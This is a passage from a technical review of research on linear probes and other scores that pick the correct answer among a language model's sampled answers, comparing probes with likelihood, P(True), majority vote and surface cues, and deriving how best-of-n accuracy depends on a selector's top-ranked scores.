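| Right and wrong answers about equally common | 32 | 45 | 50 | 78 |
| More than ten different answers, none right | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| More than ten different answers, at least one right | 23 | 19 | 38 | 56 |

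Orgad and colleagues report gains of 30 to 40 points in some categories. In their table, the probe beats greedy decoding by 42 points where one wrong answer dominates but a right one appears, by 46 where right and wrong answers compete, and by 33 where the samples scatter and at least one is right. In the main text they label the scattered category E1, but this must be a slip for E2. They define E1 questions as those with no right answer among the samples, so no selector could gain anything on them, and the probe's accuracy on them is zero in the detailed results.

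Part of the pattern follows from how the categories are defined. When one wrong answer fills at least half the pool, majority vote has to fail, and greedy decoding usually gives that same answer. Random choice is therefore a more informative baseline. In these pools, a random pick is right 15% of the time and the probe 53%, so the probe's scores carry information about which answer is right. On one question about a Welsh town that became a World Heritage Site in 2000, the model answered Caerleon 29 times and Blaenavon once, and the probe picked Blaenavon, the right answer. Orgad and colleagues chose this example from the probe's successes.

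They take the gains as evidence of a disconnect between what the model encodes and what it writes. An operator who sees 29 votes for one answer and one for another cannot tell whether the common answer is right. Following the probe corrects about half the questions where the common answer is wrong, but it scores ten points lower than majority vote where most samples are right. Across all TriviaQA questions, the probe scores four points higher than majority vote.

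Persistent errors are also hard to detect from the model's internal states. Orgad and colleagues trained further probes to predict the category from the greedy answer's activations, and the AUC was 0.84 to 0.90 for scattered answers but only 0.59 to 0.67 for a dominant wrong answer.

### Probes on unfamiliar tasks

A selector will be used on questions that differ from its training data. Orgad and colleagues therefore trained probes on each of their ten datasets and tested them on the other nine. Most of the AUCs were above 0.5, but the lowest logit in the exact answer did about as well on most pairs of datasets without any training, so the transfer does not establish that models have one general internal signal of truth. Probes transferred better between tasks that need similar skills, such as recalling facts or common-sense reasoning. Orgad and colleagues conclude that models encode several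 notions of truth, each tied to particular skills.

Their measure of transfer can also overstate how useful a probe would be for selecting answers. It takes the larger of the AUC and one minus the AUC, so a signal that reverses direction on a new task still counts. A probe with an AUC of 0.3 would score 0.7 on this measure, but if used as a selector it would tend to rank wrong answers above correct ones.

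Probes transfer better between sets of factual questions, though unevenly. Xi and colleagues trained a probe for Qwen3-14B on TriviaQA, where its AUC was 0.95. On three other sets, its AUC was 0.91, 0.83 and 0.70. The lowest figure was for SimpleQA, where the model answered under 7% of the questions correctly.

Orgad and colleagues present selection by probe as a diagnostic tool, not as a way to reduce errors. However, their appendix lists resampling and choosing by probe score as a possible remedy for questions that a model consistently gets wrong, provided the probe is specific to the task.

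### Knowledge as correct ranking

Gekhman and colleagues trained their probe on a right and a wrong answer to each question, so that it could not succeed just by recognising which questions are easy for the model. They took 2,000 questions that greedy decoding got right and paired each right answer with a wrong one sampled from the same model at temperature 2. If each question supplied only one greedy answer, most right answers would come from questions the model usually gets right and most wrong ones from questions it usually gets wrong, so a probe could learn to recognise the question and ignore the answer. Gekhman and colleagues did not test how much the pairing helps compared with the usual labels.

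They also defined a model's knowledge of a fact by how well a score ranks answers to a question about it. For a question q and a score S,

K = (pairs in which the right answer scores higher than the wrong one) / (all pairs of a right and a wrong answer).

A tie counts as a failure. K depends on the score, so one model can have different K values for likelihood, P(True) and the probe. Gekhman and colleagues say a model has hidden knowledge when K is significantly higher for an internal score, such as a probe's, than for any score based on the model's token probabilities.

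Their example is the question "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" The Volvo B58 is a bus, but B58 is also the name of a BMW engine. The table gives the scores for six answers with Gemma-2-9B, a Google model.

| Answer | Likelihood | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses (correct) | ≈ 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo (correct) | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| BMW Group | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
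| BMW engines | ≈ 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| Stellantis | ≈ 0 | ≈ 0 | 0.002 |
| **K** | **3/8** | **5/8** | **8/8** |

Pairing each of the two right answers with each of the four wrong ones gives eight pairs. Likelihood puts BMW far ahead and ranks three pairs correctly. P(True) gives Volvo Buses and BMW Group the same score, so a selector would need another rule to choose between them. The probe ranks all eight pairs correctly, but all its scores are below 0.5, so a system that accepted only answers scoring above 0.5 would reject every candidate, including the two right ones. The probe also scores Volvo only 0.015 above BMW Group, so a small error could reverse their order.

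The full test had about 1,700 questions, each asking for a person's spouse, a product's manufacturer, an artist's record label or a book's author. Besides Gemma, it used the instruction-trained versions of Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B. The probe had a higher K than any other score for all three models and all four kinds of question. Its relative gain over the best alternative averaged 40%, with 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama.

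### A thousand samples, and one added answer

Gekhman and colleagues then used the scores to select from 1,000 sampled answers per question. The bottom row shows the coverage of those samples, and all figures are percentages.

| Rule | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B | Gemma-2-9B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 16.4 | 12.3 | 11.3 | 13.3 |
| Greedy | 22.1 | 18.8 | 22.7 | 21.2 |
| Majority | 23.7 | 19.7 | 22.6 | 22.0 |
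| Likelihood | 23.6 | 20.0 | 23.2 | 22.3 |
| Probe | 25.4 | 22.0 | 23.7 | 23.7 |
| Probe, true answer added if missing | 34.5 | 33.9 | 27.6 | 32.0 |
| Perfect selector | 44.2 | 38.9 | 49.8 | 44.3 |

The probe's average selection advantage is 2.5 points out of a possible 23.1, and the probe beats likelihood, which needs no training, by 1.4 points. The gap between the probe's K and that of the other scores was widest on Gemma, yet the selection advantage was smallest there, at one point. Like AUC, K weights every pair equally, while selection depends only on the top-ranked answer.

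For 56% of the questions, none of the 1,000 samples was right. Gekhman and colleagues added the true answer to the pool whenever the model had not produced it, and the probe's accuracy rose from 23.7% to 32.0%. For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the true answer above every wrong one, though the model had never produced it. One such answer was "Volvo Buses", where the model had produced only "Volvo". Gekhman and colleagues infer that a model can rank the true answer first and still almost never write it.

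This experiment also shows how strongly a probe's accuracy depends on the pool. The added answers raised accuracy by 8.3 points with the same probe, model and questions. Every pool now contains the true answer, so the remaining errors, on 68% of the questions, are all selection failures. On the questions whose pools previously had no right answer, the probe now picks a right one only about 15% of the time.

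Even that figure may slightly overstate the probe's accuracy. The correct answers in its training data all matched the wording in the question database exactly, and the added answers come from the same database, so the probe may score them highly for their wording as well as their content. The wrong answers in the pools were still the model's own samples. Adding wrong answers chosen to score highly could have lowered the accuracy, but Gekhman and colleagues did not do this.

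### Newer models

The models in both studies date from 2023 and 2024 and have 7 to 9 billion parameters. Gekhman and colleagues say they did not test larger models because of the cost of the experiments. Selection tests published in 2026 use newer models with up to 14 billion parameters, which is still small compared with the most capable models.

Xi and colleagues tested a linear probe on two reasoning models, Qwen3-14B and Ministral-3-8B. They compared seven token positions and chose the last token before the answer, after the chain of thought has ended, because it was the only position that worked reliably across models and datasets. The probe's confidence scores were very well calibrated. On TriviaQA, its scores for Qwen3-14B differed from the observed accuracy by an average of 1.5 percentage points, compared with 17.8 for the confidence written in the model's output.

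The probe was little better at selecting answers than majority voting. The table compares, in percent, the average accuracy of Qwen3-14B's samples with the accuracy of the sample the probe scored highest.

| Question set | Average sample | Probe's choice |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 72.9 | 77.2 |
| EntityQuestions | 26.7 | 31.0 |
| NQ-open | 44.0 | 46.3 |
| SimpleQA | 6.6 | 7.6 |

Majority vote produced nearly the same gains as selecting with the probe, and both rules stayed far below coverage. This result held at every layer and with up to 32 samples per question. Across the four question sets, the probe's AUC for Qwen3-14B averaged 0.85 over all answers pooled, but only 0.65 among answers to the same question. Ranking answers by the number of samples that agreed with them worked just as well.

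The training data may be partly responsible. Xi and colleagues used about one answer per question, so the probe never had to separate two answers to the same question. Orgad and colleagues trained their probe in a similar way and found larger gains, but they took activations from the answer itself and sampled at a higher temperature, which gives more varied pools. Nobody has yet tested these differences one at a time.

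The probe remained weak at catching mistakes that a model makes consistently. Xi and colleagues also asked multiple-choice questions with the options in four orders. When Qwen3-14B chose the same wrong answer every time, the probe's average score was still 0.67.

In *HSRM*, Li and Zhu (2026) trained a selector specifically to rank answers to the same question. It has about two million parameters, far more than a linear probe, and combines activations from the end of each reasoning step. The training loss is log(1 + e^−(s − t)), where s is the score of a right answer and t is the score of a wrong answer to the same problem, averaged over all such pairs. A pair with equal scores has a loss of 0.69, and one where the right answer scores 3 higher has a loss of 0.05. Problems whose sampled answers are all right or all wrong are not used in training.

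On GSM8K with Qwen3-1.7B, this selector had an AUC of 0.71 for separating correct from incorrect answers to the same problem, and it chose a correct answer from eight samples 86.3% of the time. Across four sets of maths problems and four sizes of Qwen3 up to 14 billion parameters, it matched or beat a text-based verifier with 55 million parameters in 15 of 16 comparisons. Its accuracy carried over partly to new problems, and a selector trained only on GSM8K beat the text-based verifier on olympiad problems at every model size.

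On harder problems, the selector still often missed a right answer that was in the pool. With Llama-3.1-8B on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, it was right 56.8% of the time, while 87.1% of the pools contained a right answer. A 7-billion-parameter process verifier also still outperformed the selector on the hardest Qwen3 tests. Li and Zhu do not list majority vote among their baselines, so it is unclear how much their selector improves on choosing the most common answer.

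They also found that the best token to probe depends on how the model writes. With Qwen3-4B in its reasoning mode, the within-problem AUC was 0.67 using activations from the whole chain of thought and 0.88 using only those from the final answer section. They suggest that a model may follow a wrong idea for a while and then correct it, so activations from the middle of the reasoning can reflect an error that never reaches the answer. The better ranking raised accuracy only from 86.3% to 87.0%, possibly because few pools were left in which the choice mattered.

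Scores from a model's internal states often work better as weights in a vote than as the sole basis for choosing an answer. *One-Token Verification for Reasoning Correctness Estimation* (2026) trains a small addition to the generator that estimates whether its reasoning is correct. Averaged over several tasks, choosing the highest-scoring solution was more than ten points less accurate than a majority vote weighted by the same kind of score.

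A gain over random choice can also come from very simple cues. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) studies models that run the same layers several times. It tested a probe on 39 logic questions, each with four candidate answers that included both right and wrong ones. The probe picked a right answer 34 times, compared with 23 expected by chance, but a selector that used only features such as length and the presence of a final answer picked a right one 35 times.

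## What a probe adds to the model's outputs and to surface cues

A probe trained on right and wrong answers will use anything in the activations that correlates with correctness. That could be the result of some internal check of the answer, but it could also be the answer's length, its format, the difficulty of the question, or the verdict the model would give if asked. On natural candidate pools, any of these can raise a probe's AUC. Which of them the probe uses matters once an adversary supplies the candidates, because cues such as length are easy to fake.

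Researchers try to separate these sources by comparing the probe with scores that don't require the generator's activations, such as the generator's output probabilities, simple measurements of the text, and probes on a different model.

### A model that always answers yes

*When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026) compared a probe with the model's output probabilities on 600 short logic problems, built from 30 proof structures that were each written out in 20 subject areas. The model sees the premises and a candidate conclusion, and must answer YES or NO to whether the conclusion follows. Each problem appears twice, once with its true conclusion and once with a version that differs by a single change of meaning, which gives 1,200 trials with exact labels. The pairing rules out difficulty as an explanation, because both versions have the same premises.

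Qwen3-0.6B answered YES all 1,200 times, so its accuracy was exactly 50% and its answers carry no information about which conclusions are valid. Villuri and colleagues then trained a linear probe on the model's activations for 29 of the 30 proof structures and tested it on the remaining one, repeating this for each structure. The probe's AUC was 0.964, and it classified 89.8% of the conclusions correctly.

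This looks like a strong case of a model encoding something it fails to express. But much of the information was also present in the output, one step before the answer. The margin is the difference between two of the model's logits, or raw token scores:

m = (logit of YES) − (logit of NO).

A model that has to choose between the two words answers YES whenever the margin m is above zero. Here the margin was above zero in every trial, averaging 4.6 standard deviations above it. The margin still tended to be higher for valid conclusions, with an AUC of 0.887 without any training. The model's answers were uninformative mainly because zero was the wrong cut-off.

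Suppose a valid conclusion has a margin of 3.4 and its corrupted version has 2.5. Both are positive, so the model answers YES to both. With the cut-off at 2.93, the value Villuri and colleagues fitted, the first answer stays YES and the second becomes NO. Moving the cut-off from zero to 2.93 raised accuracy from 50% to 81% on proof structures not used in the fitting. Setting it at the median margin worked equally well and requires knowing only that half the conclusions are valid. Adding four worked examples to the prompt instead moved the average margin almost exactly to zero and raised accuracy to 81.4%. When the model reasoned at length before answering, its accuracy reached 90.2%, about the same as the probe's.

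### Selection depends on the order of the scores

The repair from 50% to 81% would not help a selector, because best-of-n uses only the order of the scores, and subtracting 2.93 from every margin leaves that order unchanged. In the example, a selector that ranks by the original margin already picks the valid conclusion. A model that outputs YES for everything can therefore be a decent selector, as long as candidates are ranked by the margin and not by the printed verdict. The margin is in effect a version of P(True), because if YES and NO are the only options, the probability of YES is σ(m), which rises with m.

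For selection, then, the comparison that counts is the probe's AUC against the margin's. The table shows both for three sizes of Qwen3.

| Measure | 0.6B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, free-form answer | 50.0% | 93.2% | 84.8% |
| Accuracy, forced to choose YES or NO | 50.0% | 92.3% | 94.3% |
| Accuracy, margin with fitted cut-off | 81.0% | 92.7% | 94.2% |
| AUC, margin | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
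| AUC, probe | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |
| Probe's lead in AUC | 0.076 | 0.010 | 0.008 |

*Rounding causes differences of 0.001 between the leads and the AUCs above them.*

The probe's lead over the margin shrinks with model size, to an AUC difference of 0.008 at 8B, where the 95% confidence interval only just excludes zero. Part of this is a ceiling effect, since the margin's AUC at 8B is already 0.980, which leaves only 0.020 to gain. The probe removes about 67% of the margin's pairwise ranking errors at 0.6B and about 40% at 8B. It could add more on a harder task, so the 0.008 difference may not hold for questions that an 8B model often gets wrong.

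The 8B model's low free-form accuracy has a different cause. Of its 1,200 replies, 113 contain neither YES nor NO. A system that uses the margin avoids this problem because it does not depend on the reply.

The margin, however, is sensitive to the wording of the prompt. Villuri and colleagues tried 120 combinations of model, phrasing, answer labels and option order. With meaningful labels such as YES and NO, accuracy varied with the cut-off, while the margin's AUC changed much less. With arbitrary labels ("B" for a valid conclusion and "A" for an invalid one), the margin of the 4B model had an AUC of 0.03 in one option order. A selector using that margin would pick the wrong conclusion almost every time. Moving the cut-off cannot fix a reversed ranking, though a few labelled examples would reveal it.

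### Which wrong answers score highly

The probe's AUC of 0.964 is an average over several kinds of wrong conclusion, but 527 of the 600 in the main test change a statement from positive to negative or the reverse. Villuri and colleagues added 503 wrong conclusions generated by fixed rules and reported the probe's AUC for each kind.

| How the wrong conclusion differs from the true one | Probe AUC |
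|---|---|
| Main clause negated | 0.994 |
| Positive and negative exchanged | 0.985 |
| "Some" strengthened to "all" | 0.975 |
| Roles swapped, as in "the client calls the server" for "the server calls the client" | 0.917 |
| Subjects of two joined statements swapped | 0.864 |
| One named thing replaced by another from the premises | 0.76–0.81 |

The probe ranks a wrong conclusion above a true one in 0.6% of pairs when the wrong conclusion is a negation, but in roughly 19% to 24% of pairs when it has a replaced name. The groups at the bottom of the table have only 22 to 46 examples each, so their exact values are uncertain. The difference is still a problem for selection, because people who write wrong answers can choose which kind to write. Someone who had seen only this table, and not the probe's scores, would replace names. The error rate could be even higher if they used the probe itself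 to pick candidates.

In two further controls, Villuri and colleagues changed the premises available to the probe. A probe trained on activations from the conclusion alone reached an AUC of 0.817 overall and 0.933 on negated conclusions. Another, trained with premises from a different problem, reached 0.828 overall. The ordinary probe scored 0.962 in this comparison. No one can tell whether a conclusion follows without seeing its premises, so a large part of the signal must come from how plausible the conclusion looks by itself.

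Role swaps leave the words unchanged and the sentence grammatical, so plausibility is little help in detecting them. On these errors, the probe without premises fell to 0.592, while the ordinary probe reached 0.915. This is good evidence that the model computes something about whether the conclusion follows, and that a probe can detect it. The comparison also shows that the overall AUC can be misleading when a selector's candidates all look plausible.

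A second task removed plausibility as a cue. An ant starts at the centre of a grid and makes a series of moves, such as three units left and two up, and the candidate answer gives its final position. Each wrong position is the true end of some other path, so it can't be identified as wrong from the position alone, and a probe given only the candidate scored exactly 0.500. On paths of four to six steps, the 0.6B model's margin had an AUC of 0.538 and the probe 0.581, so there was almost no signal to detect. On paths of two or three steps, the margin had an AUC of 0.587 and the probe 0.704.

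The probe's lead on the short paths, about 0.12, is larger than any in the logic task. This fits the idea that access to a model's internals adds most when the model has partly worked out the answer, and little when it has solved the problem or failed completely. The result comes from only one small model on one artificial task.

### Length, format and timing

In the logic and grid tasks, someone else wrote the candidates and the model only judged them. In most studies of probes, the model writes its own answers, so the text can reveal an error in many more ways. Villuri and colleagues tested this by asking models to write the conclusions themselves and comparing probes with a baseline of ten features of the visible text, covering length, format and whether the answer looked complete.

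With labels from a keyword-matching program, the text baseline had an AUC of 0.870 on new structures and the probe 0.856. Two strong language models then relabelled the answers, and the share marked fully correct fell from 15.7% to 5.5%. With the new labels, for the 4B model, the text baseline reached 0.947 and the probe 0.818. Combining the two gave no improvement, because these models mostly failed by writing fragments and half-finished conclusions, which are easy to recognise from the text alone. Because keyword labels depend partly on an answer's wording, a probe that detects wording appears to detect correctness.

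Villuri and colleagues infer that surface cues and poor labels can reproduce the published results on probes, but they showed this only on their own logic problems and did not rerun the earlier experiments. When the answer is the name of a company or person, there is no half-finished conclusion to detect, and a ten-feature baseline would have far fewer surface cues to use.

The evidence on length is mixed too. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025), a re-evaluation of methods for detecting false statements by language models, found that answer length alone often matched or beat more sophisticated detectors, and that wrong answers tended to be longer. In *Grounding Probes* (2026), length alone had an AUC of 0.664 for telling whether a response was supported by its source text, but comparing only responses of similar length lowered the probe's AUC only slightly, from 0.894 to 0.881. *Actionable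 Hallucination Detection* (2026) divided answers into four length bands. In every band, a critic based on hidden states had an AUC of at least 0.955 and beat an external judge.

So length explains some probe results and hardly affects others, and we can't tell which from a high AUC. Holding length constant leaves other cues in place, such as formatting. None of these three comparisons tested selection among answers to the same question.

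*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* tested selection among four candidates, and a simple text-based selector did as well as the probe on 39 questions. The paper attributes this to candidates that a program could not parse, usually because the model ran out of tokens before giving an answer. At least one such candidate appeared in 34 of the 39 questions, and in 26, avoiding unparseable candidates guaranteed a correct pick.

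A second test removed this shortcut by resampling until all four candidates had a readable answer. On the 32 questions with both right and wrong candidates, the probe picked correctly 27 times and the text-based selector 24 times, compared with 20.7 expected by chance. The difference between the two selectors, as a share of the questions, is 0.09 (95% confidence interval −0.06 to 0.25), which is too small to show whether the probe is better without the shortcut.

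The same study found a less obvious cue in the timing of answers. In 73 pairs of attempts at the same question, one right and one wrong, a probe on the first 48 tokens of reasoning, before the model had stated any answer, scored the right attempt higher 74% of the time. A simple classifier that counted words and letter sequences in the same tokens did so 75% of the time. In a larger set of 237 pairs, the right attempt usually stated its answer later than the wrong one. The probe ranked 76% of those pairs correctly, but only 52% of the remaining pairs, which is close to chance. A probe that has learned to score early answers lower is useful on natural pools, but a wrong solution can easily state its answer late.

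### Difficult questions and the model's own opinion

A high pooled AUC can come from differences between questions, for example between programming problems. Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026), in *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, sampled ten programs for each problem and trained probes to predict which would pass the tests. The table shows how the results for Qwen3-Coder-30B depend on where the probe takes its activations.

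| Position of the probe | Pooled AUC | AUC within a problem |
|---|---|---|
| End of the problem, before any code | 0.891 | 0.514 |
| End of the program | 0.895 | 0.620 |
| After a question asking whether the program is correct | 0.886 | 0.553 |

A probe that has not seen the program has nearly the same pooled AUC as one that has. Its AUC within a problem is close to 0.5, as it must be, because it has no information that distinguishes one candidate program from another. Probes at the other two positions are only moderately better.

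Probes on the second model, gpt-oss-20b, were more useful, with a within-problem AUC of up to 0.78. But this advantage mostly disappeared when the programs were written in a different language from the training examples. In that setting, every method had a within-problem AUC of 0.58 to 0.64 for both models. For Qwen3-Coder, the best method was the model's own probability of answering "Yes" when asked if the program was correct, which needs no training. Campos and colleagues conclude that these scores are better suited to deciding which problems need testing than to choosing among programs.

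Comparing right and wrong answers to the same question removes the effect of difficulty, but a probe may still detect the model's opinion of an answer rather than the answer's correctness. The two usually agree, so ordinary tests cannot separate them. In *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, Lu (2026) looked at the cases where they differ, which are right answers that the model rejected and wrong answers that it endorsed. Lu sampled answers to maths questions and questions about film actors from four models of 7 to 14 billion parameters, took one right and one wrong answer to each question, and asked the model that gave them whether each was correct. Lu kept only pairs where the model was at least 70% confident in both judgements.

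Lu computed the probe by subtracting the average activation for wrong answers from the average for right ones, without using the model's judgements. When Lu trained it on one subject and tested it on the other, it tended to give higher scores to wrong answers the model endorsed than to right answers the model rejected, in all eight combinations of model and subject. In these cases the probe repeats the mistake the model would make if asked.

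The test is deliberately severe because it includes only cases where asking the model fails, and it does not show how common those cases are. Lu's probe is also simpler than the logistic regression used in most studies. Still, the result suggests a weakness in using a probe as a selector. If a probe mostly follows the model's judgment on a new subject, it will probably also give a high score to a wrong answer that the model judges correct.

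### Comparing a model's activations with another model's

If a probe detects something private to the generator, a probe on a different model's activations should do worse. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) tested this with Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B. For each model, they trained probes to predict whether its answer to a question would be right. One probe used the model's own activations as it processed the question. Others used activations from the other two models, or from a text-embedding model, given the same question.

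On the full test sets, the model's own activations gave no reliable advantage over another model's. The other model's activations worked about as well for two of the three models on factual questions, and for all three in maths. This suggests that the probes mainly detect the kind of question. When Ashuach and colleagues reduced each question to its names and nouns, the probes kept between 54% and 75% of their above-chance performance on the factual sets.

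Another explanation for the missing advantage is that the models were right or wrong together on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of maths questions. A probe on Gemma can therefore predict Llama's success fairly well by predicting Gemma's own. To remove this effect, Ashuach and colleagues tested the same probes only on questions that one model got right and the other got wrong.

On these questions, a private signal appeared in all nine combinations of three models and three factual question sets. It closed about 5% of the gap between the best outside probe and a perfect AUC. The two maths sets showed no such advantage, and on one of them the outside probes were usually better. The factual advantage was absent in the early layers and grew towards the later ones, which fits the idea that it reflects whether the model has retrieved a particular fact. In a follow-up, the larger Qwen-3-32B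 showed the same advantage on two of the three factual sets.

The signal is real but weak. In the follow-up, Gemma's own probe beat the best outside probe on TriviaQA by 0.034 AUC, averaged over layers, which closed 6.8% of the gap to a perfect score. These figures imply AUCs of roughly 0.53 and 0.50, so even the better probe was barely above chance on the disputed questions. The comparison may also overstate the advantage of Gemma's own probe, because on these questions any sign in another model's activations that the other model will succeed pushes the outside probe toward the wrong prediction about Gemma.

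These probes also use only the question. The experiment therefore shows that a model's activations contain some private information about whether it will answer a factual question correctly, but not that this information helps to choose among answers.

### How much of the knowledge is hidden?

Villuri and colleagues conclude that most of what earlier work calls hidden knowledge is already in the output logits. Defenders of the original claim have a good reply, at least for factual questions. Gekhman and colleagues define knowledge by how well a score ranks answers to the same question, so a misplaced cut-off cannot lower it. They also compared the probe with P(True), which plays the same role as the YES–NO margin. P(True) was the best output-based score for every model and kind of question, but the probe still ranked answers better. Correcting the cut-off, which explains most of the logic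 result, would therefore not close this gap.

The defenders can add that scores on the logic task were close to the ceiling by 4B parameters, while the factual questions were hard for every model tested. A large internal advantage could therefore have appeared only on the factual questions. Ashuach and colleagues also found their private signal in factual questions, which Gekhman and colleagues studied too.

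The probe learned from thousands of labelled answers to the same kinds of question, while P(True) used no labels, so some of the probe's lead may come from training, for instance from learning which names are plausible as record labels or manufacturers. Removing the question and scoring only the candidate, as Villuri and colleagues did with the premises, would measure this effect directly. The lead also varies a great deal between models.

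The other objection is that Gekhman and colleagues did not include P(True), the probe's closest rival in their ranking test, when they chose among 1,000 sampled answers. It is still unknown whether the probe would pick more right answers than asking the model if each candidate is correct, even for candidates that were not adversarially chosen.

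## Why taking the highest score finds the selector's mistakes

A learned score is part correctness and part error, so taking the highest score favours answers whose errors happen to be large and positive. This happens in best-of-n even when every candidate comes from ordinary sampling and nobody is trying to deceive the selector. Suppose a selector scores 20 equally bad answers, with Gaussian (bell-shaped) errors that have a standard deviation of 0.1. On average, the top score will be 0.19 too high. With 1,000 such answers, it will be 0.32 too high, even though the selector is no less accurate.

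The selector can also score right answers too high, so inflated scores do not by themselves lower accuracy. Accuracy depends on whether right or wrong answers dominate among the very highest scores. Cobbe and colleagues' verifier did worse with more than about 400 samples, while other selectors have kept improving at every pool size researchers have tried.

### Accuracy at each score rank

Each answer has a quantile u, the share of the generator's answers to the same question that score below it. An answer at u = 0.9 scores higher than 90% of them. Let Q(u) be the average correctness of answers at quantile u. If a selector ranks well, Q(u) is low when u is small and high when u is large.

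The accuracy of best-of-n, V(n), follows directly from Q. If there are no ties, the quantiles of n independent samples are random numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1. The highest of them is below u only if all n are, which has probability uⁿ. The winner's quantile therefore has density n uⁿ⁻¹, the derivative of uⁿ, and averaging Q with these weights gives

V(n) = ∫₀¹ Q(u) n uⁿ⁻¹ du.

*Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) takes this identity from earlier work and uses it to study when more samples do harm. With n = 1, every quantile has the same weight, so V(1) is the accuracy of a single random sample. As n grows, the weight moves to the highest quantiles. The winner's average quantile is n/(n + 1). With 100 samples, 63% of winners come from the top 1% of scores, so accuracy depends mostly on a small fraction of answers that barely affects AUC.

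Here is an invented selector whose Q rises and then falls. In the bottom half of its scores, 20% of answers are right. In the next 48%, 70% are right. In the top 2%, only 10% are right, because a few wrong answers have some feature that the selector badly overrates. The winner comes from the bottom half with probability 0.5ⁿ and from below the top 2% with probability 0.98ⁿ, so

V(n) = 0.2 × 0.5ⁿ + 0.7 × (0.98ⁿ − 0.5ⁿ) + 0.1 × (1 − 0.98ⁿ).

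The last column of the table shows a second selector that is identical except that 70% of its top 2% are right.

| Samples | Top 2% mostly wrong | Top 2% mostly right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43.8% | 45.0% |
| 2 | 55.1% | 57.5% |
| 5 | 62.7% | 68.4% |
| 16 | 53.4% | 70.0% |
| 32 | 41.4% | 70.0% |
| 100 | 18.0% | 70.0% |

The first selector performs best with five samples, and with 29 or more it does worse than a random pick. Its AUC is 0.73, compared with 0.75 for the second selector. Comparing the two by AUC or best-of-two would show a small difference and miss the 52-point gap at 100 samples.

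Gui and colleagues also work out what one more sample is worth. A new sample changes the result only if it outscores the current best. The chance that the current best lies below quantile u and the new sample above it is uⁿ(1 − u), so

V(n + 1) − V(n) = ∫₀¹ uⁿ(1 − u) dQ(u).

The weight uⁿ(1 − u) is largest at u = n/(n + 1). Adding a 33rd sample therefore helps if Q is rising around the 97th percentile and hurts if it is falling there.

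They prove from this formula that V cannot change direction more often than Q does. If Q never falls, V never falls as samples are added, so a drop in a best-of-n curve means that correctness falls somewhere along the ranking. If Q has a single peak, V has at most one, and it is safe to stop at the first pool size where another sample brings no gain. A defect in the top 0.1% of scores can change accuracy by at most 3.2 points at 32 samples, but by up to 63 points at 1,000.

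### Small pools do not predict large ones

Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *ROC-n-reroll*, reach similar conclusions from the ROC curve. Suppose we accept every answer that scores above a threshold. Let F be the share of wrong answers we accept and T the share of right ones. Lowering the threshold from the top of the scale to the bottom traces the ROC curve, T(F), from (0, 0) to (1, 1). The area under it is the AUC.

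For a single question, let π be the chance that one sample is right. Dorner and colleagues prove that

V(n) = 1 − (1 − π) n ∫₀¹ ψ(F)ⁿ⁻¹ dF, where ψ(F) = (1 − π)(1 − F) + π(1 − T(F)).

The subtracted term is the probability that a wrong answer wins. Any of the n samples could be that answer, each is wrong with probability 1 − π, and it wins only if the other n − 1 samples all score lower. ψ(F) is the probability that a given one of those samples scores lower. Two verifiers with the same ROC curve on a question are therefore equally good at every pool size, even if they work differently internally.

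The gain from one sample to two depends on the whole area under the curve, but for very large pools only the slope at the origin matters. If the curve starts at (0, 0) with slope s, accuracy approaches sπ/(sπ + 1 − π) as the pool grows. In the invented example, the top 2% of scores holds 0.46% of the right answers and 3.2% of the wrong ones, so s is 0.14 and accuracy approaches 10%. If the score ranked answers at random, the slope would be 1 and accuracy would stay at π. If the curve is concave, meaning that its slope never increases from left to right, accuracy cannot fall as the pool grows.

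Accuracy on small pools and accuracy on large pools barely constrain each other, so extrapolation is unsafe. Dorner and colleagues prove that, for any verifier whose accuracy approaches a limit below 100% and any pool size you have tested, two other verifiers would give almost the same results up to that size. Beyond it, the accuracy of one would fall towards zero and the accuracy of the other would rise towards 100%. Assuming that the curve is concave rules out the fall but leaves the upper limit unknown.

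Their experiments used Qwen3 and Llama models, with each verifier rating an answer from 0 to 10 five times and averaging the ratings. They sampled 1,000 answers to each of a few maths questions, and the formula closely matched the simulated best-of-n accuracy. They estimated the ROC curves from those same answers, so the match is stronger evidence that the formula is correct than that it can predict accuracy in advance. On one GSM8K question, the verifiers gave nearly identical results with up to three samples, but their results differed with more. On the full GSM8K test set, with Qwen3-1.7B writing the answers, a 4-billion-parameter verifier did as well as a 32-billion-parameter one when choosing among a few answers, but worse when choosing among more.

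Another way to use a verifier is to keep sampling until an answer scores above a threshold. When the ROC curve is concave, this is at least as accurate as best-of-n for the same average number of samples. But as the threshold rises, its accuracy approaches the same limit as that of best-of-n, because it also comes to accept only the highest-scoring answers.

### The shape of the selector's errors

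Whether Q falls at the highest scores depends on how the selector's errors are distributed. In the simplest model, a right answer scores 1 plus an error, and a wrong answer scores only the error. An answer that scores 10 is either right with an error of 9 or wrong with an error of 10. If an error of 10 is far rarer than an error of 9, the answer is almost certainly right. If the two are about equally rare, the score is very weak evidence that the answer is right.

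The table gives the probability that an answer with a given score is right, when half of all answers are right. In the first three columns, errors on right and wrong answers follow the same distribution, with a scale of 1. Laplace errors have a sharper peak and heavier tails than Gaussian ones, and Student-t errors (here with 3 degrees of freedom) have heavier tails still. In the last column, the errors are Gaussian but twice as wide on wrong answers.

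| Score | Gaussian | Laplace | Student-t | Gaussian, wider on wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 82% | 73% | 75% | 67% |
| 3 | 92% | 73% | 75% | 45% |
| 5 | 99% | 73% | 68% | 2% |
| 10 | >99% | 73% | 60% | <1% |

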